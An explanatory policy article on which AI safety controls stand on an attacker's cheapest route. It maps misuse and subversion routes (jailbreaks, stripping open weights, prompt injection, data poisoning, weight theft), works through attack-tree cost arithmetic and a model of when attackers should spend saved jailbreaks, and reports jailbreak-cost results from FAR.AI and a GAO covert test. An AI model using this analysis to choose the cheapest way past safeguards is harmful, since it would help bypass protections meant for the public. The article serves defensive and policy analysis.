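# Which AI safety controls stand on an attacker's cheapest route

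## The routes open to an attacker and the controls on each

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. These models write software, find security flaws, answer technical questions in biology and chemistry, and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. People who want to break into networks or build weapons can use the same abilities. AI companies and governments therefore maintain controls, some built into the models and others placed around them or elsewhere in the world. A route is the full sequence of steps an attacker takes to reach a goal. Attackers rarely depend on a single route, and most controls apply to only a few of the available routes.

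### Models and how people reach them

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. A computer uses them to turn a user's text into an answer through many layers of calculation. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that a developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples to suit it to some use. Initial training costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning or running a finished model is far cheaper, and the smallest models run on an ordinary laptop. An attacker who gets hold of finished weights therefore avoids nearly all of the expense.

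The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes the range of access that developers give to their models. Some models are available only inside the company. Others can be used through an app or through an interface that lets other software send requests, and some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through such an interface. The most open models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and alter their weights. Examples include the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. A closed model is one that people can reach only through its developer's service or a licensed host. The most capable models are closed, and open-weight models match them after a delay called the capability lag. A developer that publishes weights cannot recall them, because hosting sites can take down their copies but copies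 on private machines remain.

An attacker can also use scaffolding or distillation to get more out of an available model. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and a plan of work. It sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, runs any tool the model calls, and returns the result, repeating this until the task is done. Adding tools makes the system more powerful without changing the model's weights. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. The attacker needs to be able to ask the original model a great many questions, but doesn't need access to its weights.

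### What each control does

A safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. The most common is refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline harmful requests. They reward answers that human raters prefer, and they also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. The learned tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a field. Someone who holds the weights can also use malicious fine-tuning, which is further training that removes the refusals or strengthens a dangerous skill.

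Classifiers are separate systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block those that look dangerous. An input classifier judges the user's request, and an output classifier judges the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a third design, the exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer in the context of the whole conversation and so can catch text that would look innocent alone. All three run beside the model on the host's computers, so someone running the weights on their own computer can leave them out. Developers can publish filters alongside open weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial for such a user to disable.

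Hosts also look for patterns of misuse across a customer's requests and ban offenders, which helps against attacks that no single request would reveal. Bans do little if the offender can quickly open a new account, so some hosts also check identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for a government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, before certain uses, and it asks organisations for their registration details. So far this covers only a few use cases.

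Under trusted access, a company gives stronger or less restricted models only to vetted users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot for people who defend computer systems. For its GPT-5.5 model, OpenAI set up three tiers. Ordinary users got standard safeguards, verified defenders got more precise ones, and a separate model for authorised attack testing came with stronger verification and account-level controls. Under its later Daybreak programme, OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, intended use and risk before it reduces refusals. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from 1 September 2026 individual members must log in with a passkey tied to a physical device. This is presumably because a thief who takes over a vetted account gains its privileges.

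Fine-tuning services need their own limits because they let customers change a model's weights without obtaining them. The customer supplies the examples and the company runs the training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts a public fine-tuning service as a form of "model control", in the same class as a download, because an attacker can use either to remove refusals. A provider can restrict who uses the service and monitor what they do with it.

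Other controls protect the model's weights. The research institute RAND identified 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights, in nine categories ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It concluded that defending against one category does not protect against the others, so the controls include both ordinary computer security and staff vetting. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends this approach to a company's research secrets. Its middle level of protection adds controls on insiders, and the levels meant to stop capable states add intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, which few research companies would accept readily.

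The remaining controls act outside the model. A software patch removes the flaw an intruder needs, whatever tool the intruder used to find it. Someone who needs made-to-order DNA has to buy it or make it, and suppliers can screen orders. To reduce the danger from a model that someone has tampered with, designers can limit what the model can access. NIST advises them to treat models as untrusted components and to build applications in which bad output does little damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls efforts outside the model uneven and largely untested, so these controls may not work even when they are on an attacker's route.

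### Two goals

Misuse is when a user gets a model to help with harm, and the safeguards are meant to keep that user from getting the answer. Subversion means secretly changing the behavior of a model that other people use. The attacker may be targeting those users or going through them to reach someone else. For example, a subverted coding assistant might suggest insecure code to thousands of programmers.

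NIST makes nearly the same distinction, between "misuse enablement" and "integrity violation". It also lists two other aims: disrupting a service, and extracting private information, which includes a model's weights. NIST notes that extraction is often a step toward another attack, so stealing or copying a model appears below as a route to misuse rather than a goal.

Which controls are relevant depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to misuse a model will want to remove its safeguards, and can do so if they have the weights. In subversion, the victim would keep the safeguards in place, but most of them are designed to detect dangerous requests, and the victim's requests are harmless.

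### Three kinds of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five levels by the people, time and money behind a single operation. These levels fall roughly into three kinds of attacker.

A lone novice is on the bottom step, with limited security skills, several days and up to $1,000. The next step is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. Above that is a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. A state has at least around 100 specialists, a year and $10 million. A leading state can commit 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion to its highest priorities, along with legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

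Insiders don't fit this scale well. RAND puts them on the same step as criminal groups because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, but a disgruntled researcher has far less money than a criminal group and far more access. An insider can act alone or on behalf of a group or a state, so it makes more sense to treat insiders as a route than as a fourth kind of attacker.

Another weakness of the scale is that RAND designed it for break-ins, while misuse can depend on a different skill. A trained biologist with $1,000 may be closer to a biological weapon than a gang of hackers with $1 million. Money and staff still limit which routes some attackers can take. A novice can use a published jailbreak or download a model whose refusals someone else has removed; Rescorla reports that such versions of popular models are widely available. Running the largest open-weight models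 takes hardware that a criminal group can rent but a novice may struggle to pay for. The ability to break through serious security around a leading developer's weights is mostly limited to states.

### Routes against controls

In the table, "present" means that the control can hinder the attacker on that route. "Removable" means that the control comes with the model but the attacker can remove it. "Absent" means that the attacker never encounters the control, or that it has nothing suspicious to act on.

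| Goal | Route | Refusal training | Classifiers | Account monitoring and bans | Identity checks | Limits on fine-tuning services | Security of weights | Staff vetting | Controls outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Jailbreak a hosted closed model | present | present | present | present | absent | absent | absent | present |
| Misuse | Split a task into harmless-looking pieces | absent | absent | present | present | absent | absent | absent | present |
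| Misuse | Fine-tune a closed model through its provider | removable | present | present | present | present | absent | absent | present |
| Misuse | Download an open-weight model and strip it | removable | removable | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | present |
| Misuse | Copy a closed model by distillation | absent | absent | present | present | absent | absent | absent | present |
| Misuse | Steal weights by breaking in | removable | absent | absent | absent | absent | present | absent | present |
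| Misuse | Get weights from an insider | removable | absent | absent | absent | absent | present | present | present |
| Subversion | Plant instructions in material a model will read | present | present | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | present |
| Subversion | Poison a model's training data | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | present |
| Subversion | Publish a tampered model for others to build on | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | present |
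| Subversion | Alter a model from inside its developer | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent | present | present | present |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. When an attacker splits a task, each piece is a question the developer would want the model to answer, so refusal training doesn't block it. An exchange classifier might detect the pattern within one conversation, but not when the pieces are spread over several accounts or several companies' models. Account monitoring counts as present on this route because it could in principle connect the pieces that pass through one company. Much the same is true of distillation, which is easier to detect from the volume and pattern of the questions than from the content of any one of them.

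Refusal training and the classifiers that filter outputs get most of the public attention, but they work against few of the seven routes to misuse. Refusal training works only against the plain jailbreak. Classifiers work against two routes, because a host can keep running them on a model that a customer has fine-tuned. Both fail, along with the host's other tools, once the attacker runs the weights on a private machine. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, which nobody has once the weights are public.

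This limits what a developer can achieve by adding safeguards. The usual strategy is defence in depth, which *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer covers the holes in the one before. This works against an attacker who has to get through every layer, but a better classifier on a closed model does nothing to stop someone who has downloaded a different model.

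Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a model-level safeguard, but it has no column because it works differently from the others. The model never learns the material, so malicious fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to uncover. Casper and colleagues find this promising for whole fields of science, but much less so for narrow topics or simple habits such as refusing. An attacker can also try to teach the model the missing material.

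Only the controls in the last column are present on every route. Which controls these are depends on the attacker's goal, since DNA screening does nothing to stop a network intrusion. A shared step is one that every route to a goal must pass through, and a control on it works whichever model the attacker used.

The rows also overlap. NIST points out that attacks developed on open-weight models sometimes transfer to closed ones, so an attacker can practice a jailbreak on a downloaded model before trying it on a closed one.

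The table shows which controls are present on each route, but not how hard each route is. "Present" may stand for a classifier that delays an attacker by ten minutes or by three months, and a row full of "absent" may describe a route that only a state can afford. The table also omits what an attacker gains from each route. A stolen frontier model may offer more uplift (added capability beyond that of available tools) than an older open-weight model with its refusals removed. For a new release, the corresponding measure is marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing alternatives allow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases can each have acceptable marginal risk while the total risk climbs. Ranking the controls requires knowing the cheapest route for a given attacker, counting money, time, skill, failed attempts and the risk of getting caught, because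 a control protects people only if it makes that route more expensive.

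## When blocking one route raises the attacker's cost

Security engineers can find an attacker's cheapest route by drawing an attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, goes at the top, with four ways to do that below it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly. Learning the combination branches into finding it written down or getting it from the owner, and the tree continues down to single actions an attacker could try.

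The cost of the cheapest complete attack can be calculated by working up from the bottom of the tree. The cost at each step is that of the cheapest branch if the attacker needs only one, or the sum of all the branches if the attacker needs every one. For example, an attacker who wants to learn a safe's combination by eavesdropping has to pay both to listen in on the owner and to get the owner to say the combination aloud.

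In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the defender raises that person's salary enough that the bribe would have to be $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can hire thugs to threaten the person for that amount. Schneier makes a similar point about PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users worried about whether their encryption keys were long enough, but longer keys made little difference when an attacker could much more easily record what the victim typed.

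### The arithmetic, with invented prices

Suppose an attacker has several routes to a goal, with prices r₁, r₂ and so on, and that every route also needs one shared step with price s. The attacker's price is then

price = s + min(r₁, r₂, …)

Making one route more expensive raises the attacker's minimum cost only if that route was the cheapest, and only until it costs as much as the next cheapest. If the defender instead raises the cost of the step that all routes share, the attacker's minimum cost rises by the full amount.

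The prices in this table are invented.

| Situation | Route A | Route B | Route C | Shared step | Attacker's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20,000 | $3,000 | $500 | none | $500 |
| Defender doubles the cost of A | $40,000 | $3,000 | $500 | none | $500 |
| Defender raises C instead | $20,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | none | $3,000 |
| Starting point, plus a shared step | $20,000 | $3,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $5,500 |
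| Defender raises the shared step | $20,000 | $3,000 | $500 | $7,000 | $7,500 |

Doubling the cost of route A doesn't raise the attacker's cost, because route C is still cheaper. Raising the cost of route C from $500 to $10,000 raises the attacker's cost by only $2,500, because the attacker switches to route B at $3,000. To raise it further, the defender has to make B more expensive and, once B also reaches $10,000, both B and C. Defending routes one by one therefore gets more expensive as their number grows. Adding $2,000 to the cost of the shared step raises the attacker's cost by the full $2,000.

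A step is shared by all routes only if there is no way around it. If an attacker can make a piece of DNA instead of ordering it, screening by suppliers can only make the DNA as hard to get as it is to make. We have to look to the evidence from human trials to judge whether real attacks have steps that nobody can avoid.

In the example so far, every attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and the attacker can keep trying, a route that costs c per attempt and works with probability p costs c/p per success on average. Suppose route C costs $500 per attempt and works 5% of the time, while route B costs $3,000 and works 60% of the time. A success then costs $10,000 on average by route C and $5,000 by route B. Route B is cheaper per success, so a defender who concentrated on C because each attempt was cheap would be working on the wrong route.

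Because expected cost is the cost per attempt divided by the chance of success, a control can work without stopping an attack completely. Halving route B's success rate to 30% doubles its expected cost to $10,000. Banning accounts after each failed attempt mostly hurts attackers who use unreliable methods. If replacing a banned account costs $200, route C gets $3,800 more expensive, because it fails 19 times on average for each success. Route B, at its original 60% success rate, gets only about $133 more expensive.

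Unreliable help costs an attacker even more when they discover the failure late. Suppose they must pay for the $5,000 shared step before finding out whether the earlier work was any good, as when someone buys laboratory materials and then learns that the instructions were wrong. Each success then costs about $13,300 by route B and $110,000 by route C. A model that gives wrong answers often enough may therefore be little use to such an attacker, even if it never refuses.

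### Marginal risk

Publishing a model's weights gives attackers a new route. At the starting point in the table, the attacker's cheapest route costs $500, so a new $4,000 route would make no difference, but a new $200 route would cut the cost by $300. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses marginal risk to make this kind of comparison between open-weight models and a baseline of closed models and older technologies such as web search.

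*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, lists six steps for assessing the risk that releasing an open model would add. The assessor specifies the threat, estimates how large the risk already is without open models, and examines how well existing defences deal with it. The assessor then gathers evidence of what the release would add, analyses how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

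Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. For instance, a study might show that a model answers a dangerous question without checking whether a search engine answers it too. They argue that part of the dispute over open models arose because studies covered different steps and made different assumptions. They also expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. Their survey dates from February 2024 and concerns much weaker models than today's, so its findings are more dated than its method.

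Marginal risk depends on uplift as well as price. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. If ten releases each cut the attacker's price by 10%, it falls to about 35% of where it started, though no single release looks like a large change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that total risk can climb, and this is one way it can happen. The price doesn't go back up afterwards, because nobody can recall published weights.

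### Attackers who need a profit

Under the minimum-cost rule, a system is only as secure as its weakest link. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that security can instead depend on the best defender, or on the sum of all the defenders' efforts. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, uses the sum-of-efforts model to explain why most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year, even though most people have some weakness that a determined criminal could exploit.

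Someone who attacks people in bulk has to make money on average, across all the targets. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Many bad security habits persist because nobody can profit from exploiting them.

For attackers who want money, the cheapest route also has to cost less than it brings in. A control can work by raising the cost above that level, even if the route stays open. But an AI model that could find those dogs' names for a fraction of a cent each might make the attack profitable without any change in the banks' defences. The profit argument also offers little reassurance about someone who wants to build a weapon, because they need only one success and aren't trying to make a profit.

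### Whether blocked attackers switch

The minimum-cost rule assumes full displacement, meaning every attacker who finds one route blocked moves to the next cheapest. Researchers have studied displacement in terrorism, street crime and bank fraud for decades, with mixed results.

Airport security comes closest to the assumption. US airports began installing metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports in other countries soon followed. Before that, there were over 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to examine how different kinds of attack affected one another. In Sandler's summary of the result in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (2003), the detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage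 incidents away from aircraft and 7 more assassinations. After the US fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the embassies increased. Sandler considers the replacement attacks more harmful to society than the ones the barriers prevented.

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database, describes a 2006 meta-analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that combined five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6 per period, other attacks rose by about 7, and the total did not change significantly. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so the five are not independent tests. The result is also compatible with a modest rise or fall in total attacks.

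Enders and Sandler found that some kinds of terrorist attack rise and fall together, so blocking one kind doesn't always increase the others. Sandler advises going after terrorists' resources, since having less money and fewer people should reduce attacks of every kind. In an attack tree, resources are a shared step. Bocchino's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* reports that Enders agreed, and thought that freezing assets and reducing terrorist numbers had worked better than guarding particular targets.

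Studies of ordinary crime, by contrast, usually did not find that blocking one opportunity moved crime elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, the practice of making particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. It found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27%, crime also fell outside the targeted area or type of crime. Where displacement did occur, it was smaller on average than the reduction in crime that the project achieved. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies covering medium-sized and large areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

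Measurement may account for some of the difference. Researchers evaluating a project in one neighbourhood can count burglaries in the next, but would probably miss a burglar who had switched to online fraud. The offenders differ too. Many thieves take an opportunity when they see one and may not look for another if it disappears, while a terrorist group has a lasting aim and can plan around an obstacle.

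Payment cards fall between these two cases, and banks have published detailed figures on them for years. Britain made chip and PIN compulsory in 2005. The chip made cards harder to copy, and the PIN made stolen ones harder to use in shops, but neither protected purchases online or by phone. The table below gives fraud losses on UK cards. The figures for 2004 and 2008 come from Electronic Payments International, those for 2012 from Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, and those for 2025 from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

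| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchases (online, phone, mail) | £150.8m | £328.4m | £245.8m | £423.5m |
| Counterfeit cards | £129.7m | £169.8m | £42.1m | £4.7m |
| Lost or stolen cards | £114.4m | £54.1m | £55.2m | £109.8m |

Between 2004 and 2008, losses on lost and stolen cards halved, while losses on remote purchases more than doubled. Counterfeiting dipped and then rose again because criminals copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies in countries without chip terminals. Counterfeiting fell steeply only from 2009, as those countries installed chip terminals. The chip was just as hard to copy in 2006 as in 2012, but criminals could easily get around it until the terminals abroad changed.

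Displacement explains only part of the rise in remote fraud. Electronic Payments International reports that online shopping grew by 524% between 2001 and 2008, while losses on remote purchases grew by 243%, so losses probably fell as a share of online spending. Card fraud as a whole also fell as a share of card spending, from 0.14% in 2004 to 0.12% in 2008, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*, and to 0.057% in 2025, according to UK Finance. Criminals moved to remote fraud, but they did not recover everything they would have taken in a growing market.

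The United States adopted chips a decade later. According to the Federal Reserve (2018), chip payments rose from 3.2% to 26.4% of the value of in-person card payments between 2015 and 2016. In-person fraud fell from $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion, and remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Total fraud stayed at about $13.50 per $10,000 spent. This looks like nearly full displacement from in-person to remote fraud, although the data cover only one year and remote fraud may have been growing anyway.

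France then strengthened security on the next route, online payments. King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, reports that by 2017 French banks had given 98% of cardholders stronger identity checks for online payments, and 73% of merchants supported a system for online authentication. The rate of remote fraud fell sharply in 2016 and 2017, and total card fraud fell by nearly 10% in 2017. Australia left a gap by adding chip readers to cash machines later than to shops, and fraudsters kept using counterfeit cards at the machines through 2016.

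A control can also reduce what an attacker gains after switching routes. UK Finance says that criminals now trick customers into revealing the one-time passcodes meant to protect online payments. But the average loss in a remote purchase case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled. Criminals therefore needed many more victims to steal a similar amount.

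All these British figures leave out losses that banks refused to refund. Light Blue Touchpaper, a security blog, points out that when banks introduced password checks for online purchases, their new terms could make customers liable for fraud that passed the check. Some of the recorded fall may therefore come from losses shifting from banks to customers.

It seems sensible to assume that organised attackers with a fixed goal and a close substitute will all switch routes when one is blocked, but too pessimistic to assume the same of opportunists. Many people who misuse AI models probably have a close substitute. For example, someone who wants help writing malicious software can try another model within minutes, which is much easier than switching from hijacking planes to taking hostages.

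### Objections to the minimum-cost rule

Real attackers don't know every route or what each would cost. Someone who has heard of only one route may stop when it is blocked, even if a cheaper one exists, so a control on a well-known route can help. The benefit probably doesn't last long, because methods spread. Sandler describes how terrorists learned of new techniques from the news and quickly copied them. Published jailbreaks and ready-made models without safeguards can spread in the same way, so later attackers don't have to find a route themselves.

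Attackers also differ in skill and money, as Schneier emphasised. No route is cheapest for all of them, so the rule has to be applied to one kind of attacker at a time. In the invented example, route C costs $500 for a 5% chance of success and route B costs $3,000 for a 60% chance. An attacker with $2,000 can't afford route B but can try route C four times, which gives about a 19% chance of at least one success. An attacker with $3,000 does better to choose route B, because six tries at route C give only about a 26% chance. Blocking route C would stop the poorer attacker and hardly affect the richer one. Similarly, a control that barely hinders a state may still be worth having if it stops most novices.

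Fear of detection can matter more than money. *Testing a rational choice model* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) found fewer new hijacking attempts when metal detectors and police at checkpoints made hijackers more certain of being caught. Harsher punishment seems to have less effect. Sandler reports that US laws passed in 1984 to raise penalties and offer rewards for information had no measurable effect on terrorism against Americans, partly because attackers abroad did not expect to face an American court. The rule can count fear of detection as part of a route's cost. Account monitoring discourages a cautious attacker from using a hosted model, but makes a downloaded model more attractive because no company is watching.

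The formula ignores that some attackers give up. At the starting point in the first table, an attacker who values the goal at $2,000 will pay $500 for route C. If the defender raises the cost of C above $2,000, that attacker stops, because the next cheapest route costs $3,000. How often attackers give up depends on how much they want the goal, and Schneier notes that some terrorists are willing to die for theirs. Against them, raising the cost helps mainly when it exceeds what the group can pay.

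Attackers may also be saving their best methods. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on AI misuse, sets out a simple model of someone who has found a strong jailbreak and must decide when to use it. Using it makes it easier for the developer to discover and fix, but waiting gives access to more capable models. Suppose that the chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months. Its value grows by a fixed amount, equal to what it is worth today, each time model capability doubles, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting t months is then

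2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)

and the best time to wait is h/ln 2 − τ months, or no time at all if that number is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, based on how quickly the evaluation group METR finds that models are becoming able to complete longer tasks. With a half-life of one year, the attacker should wait 13 months and can expect nearly twice the value of immediate use. If the half-life is under about three months, waiting doesn't pay.

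If attackers reason this way, tests and records of misuse make current safeguards look stronger than they are, because they include only the methods people were willing to reveal. The essay offers no direct evidence that attackers stockpile methods, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups do, as others already do with software flaws. The result also depends on how the value of misuse grows, since an attacker who needs help this month, or whose task today's models already do well enough, gains little by waiting.

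Developers could aim to find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep their half-life below three months, which under the model would remove attackers' reason to save them. This works only for hosted AI models, because a jailbreak for a downloaded model keeps working on that copy for as long as its owner keeps it.

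## What it costs to break the safeguards of closed models

Jailbreaking a hosted model takes no special hardware and no break-in, so many attackers will probably try it first. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four closed models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $58. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their methods would cost over $14,000.

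### FAR.AI's test

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500 by hand. Every attack was fixed in advance, so none was adjusted in response to the model's answers.

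The team tried the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half sought technical information with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were less technical and made the harmful purpose obvious. Without a jailbreak, the models almost always refused. Even with ten attempts at each request, Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

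Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they ran it on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of a field's requests counted as a universal jailbreak for that model.

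| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-made attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert's attacks did well in the same fields as the random ones, which suggests that the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently. This kind of expertise made no difference to the number of universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood all 1,500 attacks, as did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

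A newer model is not always safer. Ten of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, and none did on Grok 4.5. But the random attacks produced more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

No universal jailbreak worked on any of the four models in biology. This contradicts FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which says $58 is enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field. The announcement also puts the cost for cyber alone at $24.

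### How the price is calculated

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing what the team spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. That implies total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and about $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The price for a single field can be lower than the overall price because a jailbreak that works in several fields is counted in each of them but only once in the overall total.

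A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop there. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate the cost to an attacker who works through the attacks in random order. The attacker tests each one on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. The attacker then tests those that pass on 95 more requests, for 103 in total, and stops at the first attack that succeeds on at least 75%. By a standard statistical calculation, 103 requests are enough to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of wrongly rejecting the stronger one.

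The expected cost is then

cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of attacks that survive the first check, and N is the number of attacks in the pool. W is the expected number of attacks that pass both checks, which the team calculates by adding up each attack's chance of passing. R corrects for near-duplicates, because an attacker takes longer to find a successful attack when ten of them are variations on one idea than when they are ten different ideas.

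Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pool holds 1,000 attacks, 10% survive the first check, 20 should pass both checks, and each attempt costs 10 cents. If the attacker makes 17.5 attempts per attack on average and tries 50 attacks to find a good one, that takes 875 attempts and costs $87.50. If near-duplicates double the number of attacks the attacker has to try, the cost is $175.

The team's own results, by field, were as follows.

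| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

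These are the figures to compare with the $14,200 bound, because they come from the same formula. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest field by the simple average, at $24, but by this formula it is the most expensive of the four fields in which the testers broke the model, at $206. An attacker who skipped the first check and tested every attack in full would pay between $719 and $954 on Grok 4.5 in those fields, and between $1,900 and $6,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

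When no attack succeeds, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, but a run of failures doesn't prove that success is impossible. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since at that rate all 1,000 would fail about 5% of the time. W could therefore be as high as 3, so the team puts 3 into the formula to get the lowest expected cost reasonably consistent with the failures. The true cost might be $15,000 or $15 million, or there might be no universal jailbreak of this kind to find.

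The bound is also the same $14,200 for all 12 combinations of model and field in which the team found nothing. It reflects how much testing they did, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

### What the price leaves out

The formula counts only what the model's provider charges for each attempt. It leaves out the attacker's time, the work of building the tools, and the accounts lost to bans, so Timm and colleagues treat their prices as a measure of relative difficulty for anyone who doesn't have FAR.AI's software. A novice's time alone would probably be worth more than $58. These omissions should distort comparisons between models less than they distort the dollar figures, although the price would understate the difficulty of attacking a provider that bans accounts quickly.

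Automated attacks that adapt to a model's responses can do better than fixed attacks against the strongest defences, though they cost more to run.

The test probably missed some jailbreaks. AI graders decided whether each attack had worked, and the team checked 600 of the answers by hand. The graders had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including a third of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% on average, below the 75% it needed to count as universal. Attacks could still reach 75%, as ten did in biology on Grok 4.3, and graders may miss fewer of the detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces. Even so, the biology result for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is less reassuring than it looks. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI,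 because the team read 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks.

An attacker with one plan may not need a universal jailbreak. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that its investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained plans for building an explosive or attacking the electrical grid. Each plan took under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The GAO probably tested older models than FAR.AI did. It also labelled the platforms A to D, so its summary doesn't show which platform produced which plan.

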